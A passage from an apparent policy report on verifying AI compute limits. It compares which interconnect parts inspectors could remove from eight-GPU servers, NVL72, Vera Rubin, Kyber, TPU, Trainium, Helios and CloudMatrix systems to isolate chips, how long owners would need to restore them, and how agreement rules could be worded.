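The method works on nearly every large AI machine in use, but the parts worth removing differ between designs. In an eight-GPU server, they are the network cards. In Nvidia's newer racks, they are still the switch trays, and in Huawei's CloudMatrix, they are whole cabinets of switches and thousands of optical transceivers. Some machines have no separate switch.

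### Eight-GPU servers and plug-in cards

Before the NVL72, the usual machine for training was a server with eight GPUs on one large circuit board, which Nvidia calls HGX. The A100 version of the board also carries six NVSwitch chips, the H100 version four and the B200 version two. Manufacturers solder these chips to the board, so removing them might ruin it.

An agreement can leave the NVLink switches in eight-GPU servers in place, because eight GPUs are already a small group. At the training speed Nvidia reports for DeepSeek-V3, eight H100s cut off from everything else would need almost 11 years to reach 10^24 operations, compared with an estimated 7.6 years for a fully stripped GB200 tray. The H100s would also keep their full NVLink speed for inference. Eight B200s would take a little under four years. Inspectors would still need to have the network cards removed and the storage and management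 links slowed, as in a GB200 rack.

Most H100 servers have plug-in network cards that technicians can easily remove. Removing the networking hardware from the HGX B300 is harder because Nvidia moved the ConnectX-8 network chips onto the same board as the GPUs. Technicians can remove only the transceivers, which are easy to replace. Filling the empty sockets with resin would be more secure, but the owner couldn't easily undo it.

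Other GPUs come as PCIe cards, which fit into ordinary servers. Some have no NVLink. Others, such as the H200 NVL, use a small bridge that clips across the tops of two or four cards and lifts off by hand. Without it, the cards can still exchange about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction through the server's PCIe slots. Removing the bridges would slow large models but add little protection because each bridge connects so few cards, so here too the network cards matter more.

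### Vera Rubin: missing trays no longer stop the rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300, has the same arrangement of compute trays, switch trays and cable cartridges as a GB200 rack, but Nvidia has doubled the NVLink bandwidth to 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU.

According to Nvidia, a Rubin rack, unlike a GB200 rack, keeps operating "even if multiple switch trays are unavailable". *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a copy of Nvidia's text published by its partner WWT, adds that the system reroutes traffic when a switch goes offline. Neither source gives the minimum number of switch trays the rack needs to keep operating.

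Each tray provides a ninth of the bandwidth, or 400 gigabytes per second per GPU. If the rack can run on a single tray, its GPUs would have as much NVLink bandwidth as the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, although a Rubin GPU computes much faster and would spend more time waiting for data. Removing eight of the nine trays might therefore achieve little, even though it looks strict. However, leaving some trays in would be a workable way to set the NVLink speed, which it isn't in a GB200.

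Removing all nine trays still ends switched NVLink, but each GPU keeps 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, four times as much as in a GB200. According to Chu and colleagues, 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for most of its training computation, is about 3.5 times as fast. Bandwidth has therefore grown about as much as computing speed, so the earlier estimate that large runs would take three to six times as long probably applies here too.

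However, isolation becomes less effective. If training speeds up by the full 3.5 times, one isolated rack reaches 10^24 operations in about six weeks instead of five months, and a four-GPU tray reaches the same total in about two years instead of 7.6.

Removing the network cards from a Vera Rubin tray also removes its main storage. In a GB200, the drives are separate from the ConnectX cards, so a technician can remove the cards and leave the drives for storing approved models. Chu and colleagues describe a different layout for Vera Rubin, in which each of the four plug-in modules at the front of a tray holds two ConnectX-9 chips, two transceiver sockets and one drive slot, and the ConnectX-9 manages the drive. The tray's BlueField-4 has its own 512-gigabyte drive, but that is only a third of what Kimi K3 needs, and inspectors may want the BlueField removed as well.

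The parties could commission a replacement module with a drive but no network port. Somebody would have to design it, and both sides would have to trust it. They could also leave the modules in place and block the transceiver sockets, which is simpler but easier to reverse.

Vera Rubin racks would also be quicker to restore. Nvidia says assembling a compute tray takes five minutes instead of nearly two hours, because the modules plug into a circuit board and need no internal cables. At five minutes per tray, refitting the network modules in 1,000 racks would take 1,500 technician-hours, compared with the 30,000 assumed for GB200 racks, and a crew of 100 could finish in two days. This estimate leaves out coolant connections, testing and faults, but the faster refitting makes it even more important to move the parts off site.

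More companies may soon be able to make compatible equipment. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, Dotson (2026) reports that Nvidia gave the main Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project in October 2026. The announcement doesn't mention the switch chip, which is still the hardest part to copy.

### Kyber replaces the cables with a circuit board

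Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, has 144 GPUs. SemiAnalysis examined a prototype with 36 compute blades and 12 switch blades. Each switch blade holds six switch chips, for a total of 72. The blades plug into two large circuit boards called midplanes, which replace the copper spine. SemiAnalysis expects the design to change before production.

The basic method should still work because the switch blades are removable. As with a GB200, someone might then try to connect the GPUs directly by putting passive wiring in the empty slots. Removing the midplanes would prevent this, but it isn't clear whether the compute blades can run without them.

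The midplane would be much harder to replace than a cable cartridge. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a 78-layer board made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000. Destroying the midplanes could therefore delay restoration longer than destroying a GB200's spine, at least until factories learn to make midplanes reliably.

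On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that problems in making the midplane had delayed Nvidia's Kyber rack by more than 12 months, to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed the claim and added that a stopgap design had also been dropped because customers objected. According to Wallstreetcn, the stopgap would have placed two existing racks back to back and linked them with copper.

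Nvidia denied the delay. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) quotes the company's position that its product roadmap is unchanged, but no new date. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that he didn't address the reported Kyber delay. A product can slip while the roadmap stays unchanged, so Nvidia's denial doesn't rule out a delay.

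If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia will fill the gap with more 72-GPU racks. Negotiators would then have fewer designs to deal with, and procedures written for switch trays and cable cartridges would cover most of Nvidia's new machines until 2028.

### When there is no transceiver to unplug

The scale-out network is also moving to co-packaged optics. In an ordinary switch, electrical signals travel from the switch chip to transceivers at the front of the box. With co-packaged optics, the parts that convert electricity to light sit beside the chip, and fibres run from there to the front panel. Nvidia is making the change mainly to reduce power use and failures.

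Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*, describes one of the first of these switches, a Quantum-X InfiniBand model with 144 ports running at 800 gigabits per second. It has no transceiver sockets. These parts still come off:

- The lasers are in 18 plug-in modules at the front, each supplying light to eight ports. Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking* explains that technicians can replace them while the core of the switch stays sealed.
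- The fibres unplug from connectors on the front panel.
- Six optical assemblies detach from the switch package, according to Optics & Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories*. They are inside a liquid-cooled box, so this is a workshop job. In the Ethernet version, Nvidia solders the optical parts down.
- The whole switch slides out of its rack.

Removing a switch's laser modules would quickly disable its optical links, and there are far fewer laser modules to count than transceivers. By Mujtaba's figures, a cluster of 10,368 GPUs uses 216 of these switches, and so about 3,900 laser modules. But the modules are small and plug in from the front, so they have the same weakness as transceivers, and removing the whole switch is safer.

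Neither measure replaces removing the network cards, because the owner could connect them to an ordinary switch. The GPU end of the link also hasn't changed yet. Nvidia shows a Quantum-X switch connecting GB300 racks that still use plug-in transceivers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* reports that the Ethernet version is in full production, but Chu and colleagues expect the model with ordinary transceivers to be more common.

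Optics will eventually carry NVLink too. Nvidia's planned NVL576 system would join eight racks of 72 GPUs into one NVLink network, with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make only small test volumes of it. Removing every Ethernet and InfiniBand card from such a system would still leave the racks connected at high speed over NVLink. An inspector used to the GB200, where NVLink stays inside the rack, could miss the optical links.

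### Machines without a switch

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, connect directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Each TPU v4 rack holds 64 chips in a four-by-four-by-four cube, according to Google's published description. Copper links join the chips inside the rack. Fibres run from the faces of the cube to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to connect one rack's fibres to another's. The whole system has 4,096 chips. Google's later Ironwood system has up to 9,216, each with 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions.

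The optical switches are separate machines, so removing them is straightforward. Each rack's 64 chips would then be disconnected from the other racks, and an Ironwood rack on its own would probably need about six months to reach 10^24 operations, if it trained as efficiently as a GB200 rack.

An owner could replace an optical circuit switch with plain fibre cables joining the racks in a fixed pattern, because the switch only steers light and doesn't read the data. Google could no longer rearrange the system or route around a broken rack, but it could still train models. Inspectors should therefore have the transceivers in the TPU racks removed too. Google designed special ones for the TPU v4, which makes them harder to buy than Nvidia's. Removing the copper cables inside the rack as well would leave trays of four chips.

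Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer links 64 chips directly, without switches, so the cables are the only separate part to remove. The larger version of its Trainium3 UltraServer connects 144 chips through switches, at roughly 2.5 terabytes per second per chip. The method should work on it much as it does on an NVL72. Amazon designs this equipment for its own data centres, so it has few owners, but outsiders have less documentation than Nvidia's customers do.

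Nvidia now also sells a rack without switches, the Groq 3 LPX, which is built for inference and has 256 chips in 32 trays. Nvidia says a spine of two cable cartridges connects the chips directly. These cartridges have the same outer shape as those in its GPU racks, so inspectors would have to check part numbers or test the wiring to tell whether a cartridge leads to switches or joins chips to each other.

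### AMD and Huawei

AMD's Helios rack resembles the NVL72. It has 72 GPUs and, according to AMD, 260 terabytes per second of total scale-up bandwidth, the same figure Nvidia gives for Vera Rubin. The switches are in separate trays, so removal should work. Replacing them would be easier than replacing NVLink switches, because server maker HPE's version uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip that many companies buy for ordinary networks. An owner could try to salvage chips from other equipment, but the tray and its software would still be specific to Helios.

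Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 differs most from the GB200 rack. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 12 computing cabinets, and four more cabinets hold switches. Huawei's 2025 paper on the system reports that each chip has 392 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction on the scale-up network. That is less than half of what a GB200 GPU has, but the network connects more than five times as many chips as the GB200 rack's does.

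Copper can't carry signals that fast between so many cabinets, so this scale-up network is optical. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it needs 5,376 transceivers, or 14 per chip. Removing the transceivers from an NVL72 cluster doesn't affect its scale-up network, but removing them from a CloudMatrix splits the scale-up network into separate eight-chip servers. The chips within each server stay connected at full speed through onboard switch chips. At 40% of maximum speed, an isolated server would take more than 12 years to perform 10^24 operations, while the complete system would take a little over three months.

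That is an excellent result for an inspector, but the owner could soon reverse it. At a minute each, 11 technicians could put back all 5,376 transceivers in about a day, and China has large transceiver manufacturers. The four switch cabinets are a better target because they are big, easy to count and full of Huawei's own chips. Removing the transceivers as well as the cabinets would stop the owner from connecting the servers' fibres directly to each other. Inspectors would also have to deal with a separate scale-out network, which gives each chip another 400 gigabits per second.

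### Writing rules that survive the next product

A rule requiring the owner of each rack to hand over "nine switch trays containing 18 switch chips" would fit a GB200 rack but not some others. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 switch chips, the Kyber prototype has 72, and Google's racks have none. The number of GPUs is also ambiguous. Nvidia first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, and later renamed it NVL72. An Nvidia post still describes Kyber as connecting 576 GPUs, although the company now counts 144.

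Two racks with the same name could also need different procedures, because customers change the parts. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace Vera Rubin's BlueField module with their own network hardware.

The main text of an agreement could instead limit how much computing power one isolated group may contain and how much data may leave it per second. A technical annex would list the parts to remove from each product, and a joint commission would update it before a new design entered service. The limit should apply to computing power rather than the number of chips because a group of four GPUs trains several times faster when the GPUs improve. The two sides would also have to compare how long their racks would take to restore, since an agreement that removed Nvidia switch trays from one country and only transceivers from the other would be badly unbalanced.

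No public count seems to break down the world's installed AI computing by rack design. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Chu and colleagues report that most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are in NVL72-type racks rather than eight-GPU servers. Procedures for NVL72-type racks, eight-GPU servers and Google's TPUs would therefore probably cover most of the world's AI computing, but not China's domestic systems.

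The speeds in the table count both directions. "Isolated" assumes that inspectors also deal with storage and management links.

| Design | Scale-up group | Speed per chip | Best parts to remove | What is left | Who makes those parts | Share of installed computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX servers | 8 GPUs | 0.9 TB/s (H100), 1.8 TB/s (B200) | Network cards; the switches are soldered down | Isolated 8-GPU servers | Nvidia and others | Most of Nvidia's pre-Blackwell training GPUs; a minority of Blackwell |
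| PCIe cards | 1 to 4 GPUs | Up to 0.9 TB/s with a bridge | Network cards, then bridges | GPUs linked through one server | Nvidia and others | No figure found |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | All switch trays and network cards | 4-GPU trays | Nvidia | Most Blackwell GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | 3.6 TB/s | All switch trays and network modules | 4-GPU trays without their main drives | Nvidia | Small; shipments are recent |
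| Kyber | 144 GPUs | 3.6 TB/s (prototype) | Switch blades, perhaps midplanes, and network hardware | Probably 4-GPU blades | Nvidia and circuit-board makers | None yet |
| Google Ironwood | Up to 9,216 TPUs | 1.2 TB/s | Optical switches and transceivers | 64-chip racks | Google and its suppliers | No figure for Ironwood alone |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Up to 144 chips | About 2.5 TB/s | Switches and network cards | Small groups; size depends on the board wiring | Amazon and its suppliers | No figure found |
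| AMD Helios | 72 GPUs | 3.6 TB/s | Switch trays and network cards | Separate compute trays | Broadcom (switch chips), HPE and others | Little or none |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 chips | 0.78 TB/s | Switch cabinets, transceivers and scale-out links | 8-chip servers | Huawei and Chinese optics makers | No figure found |
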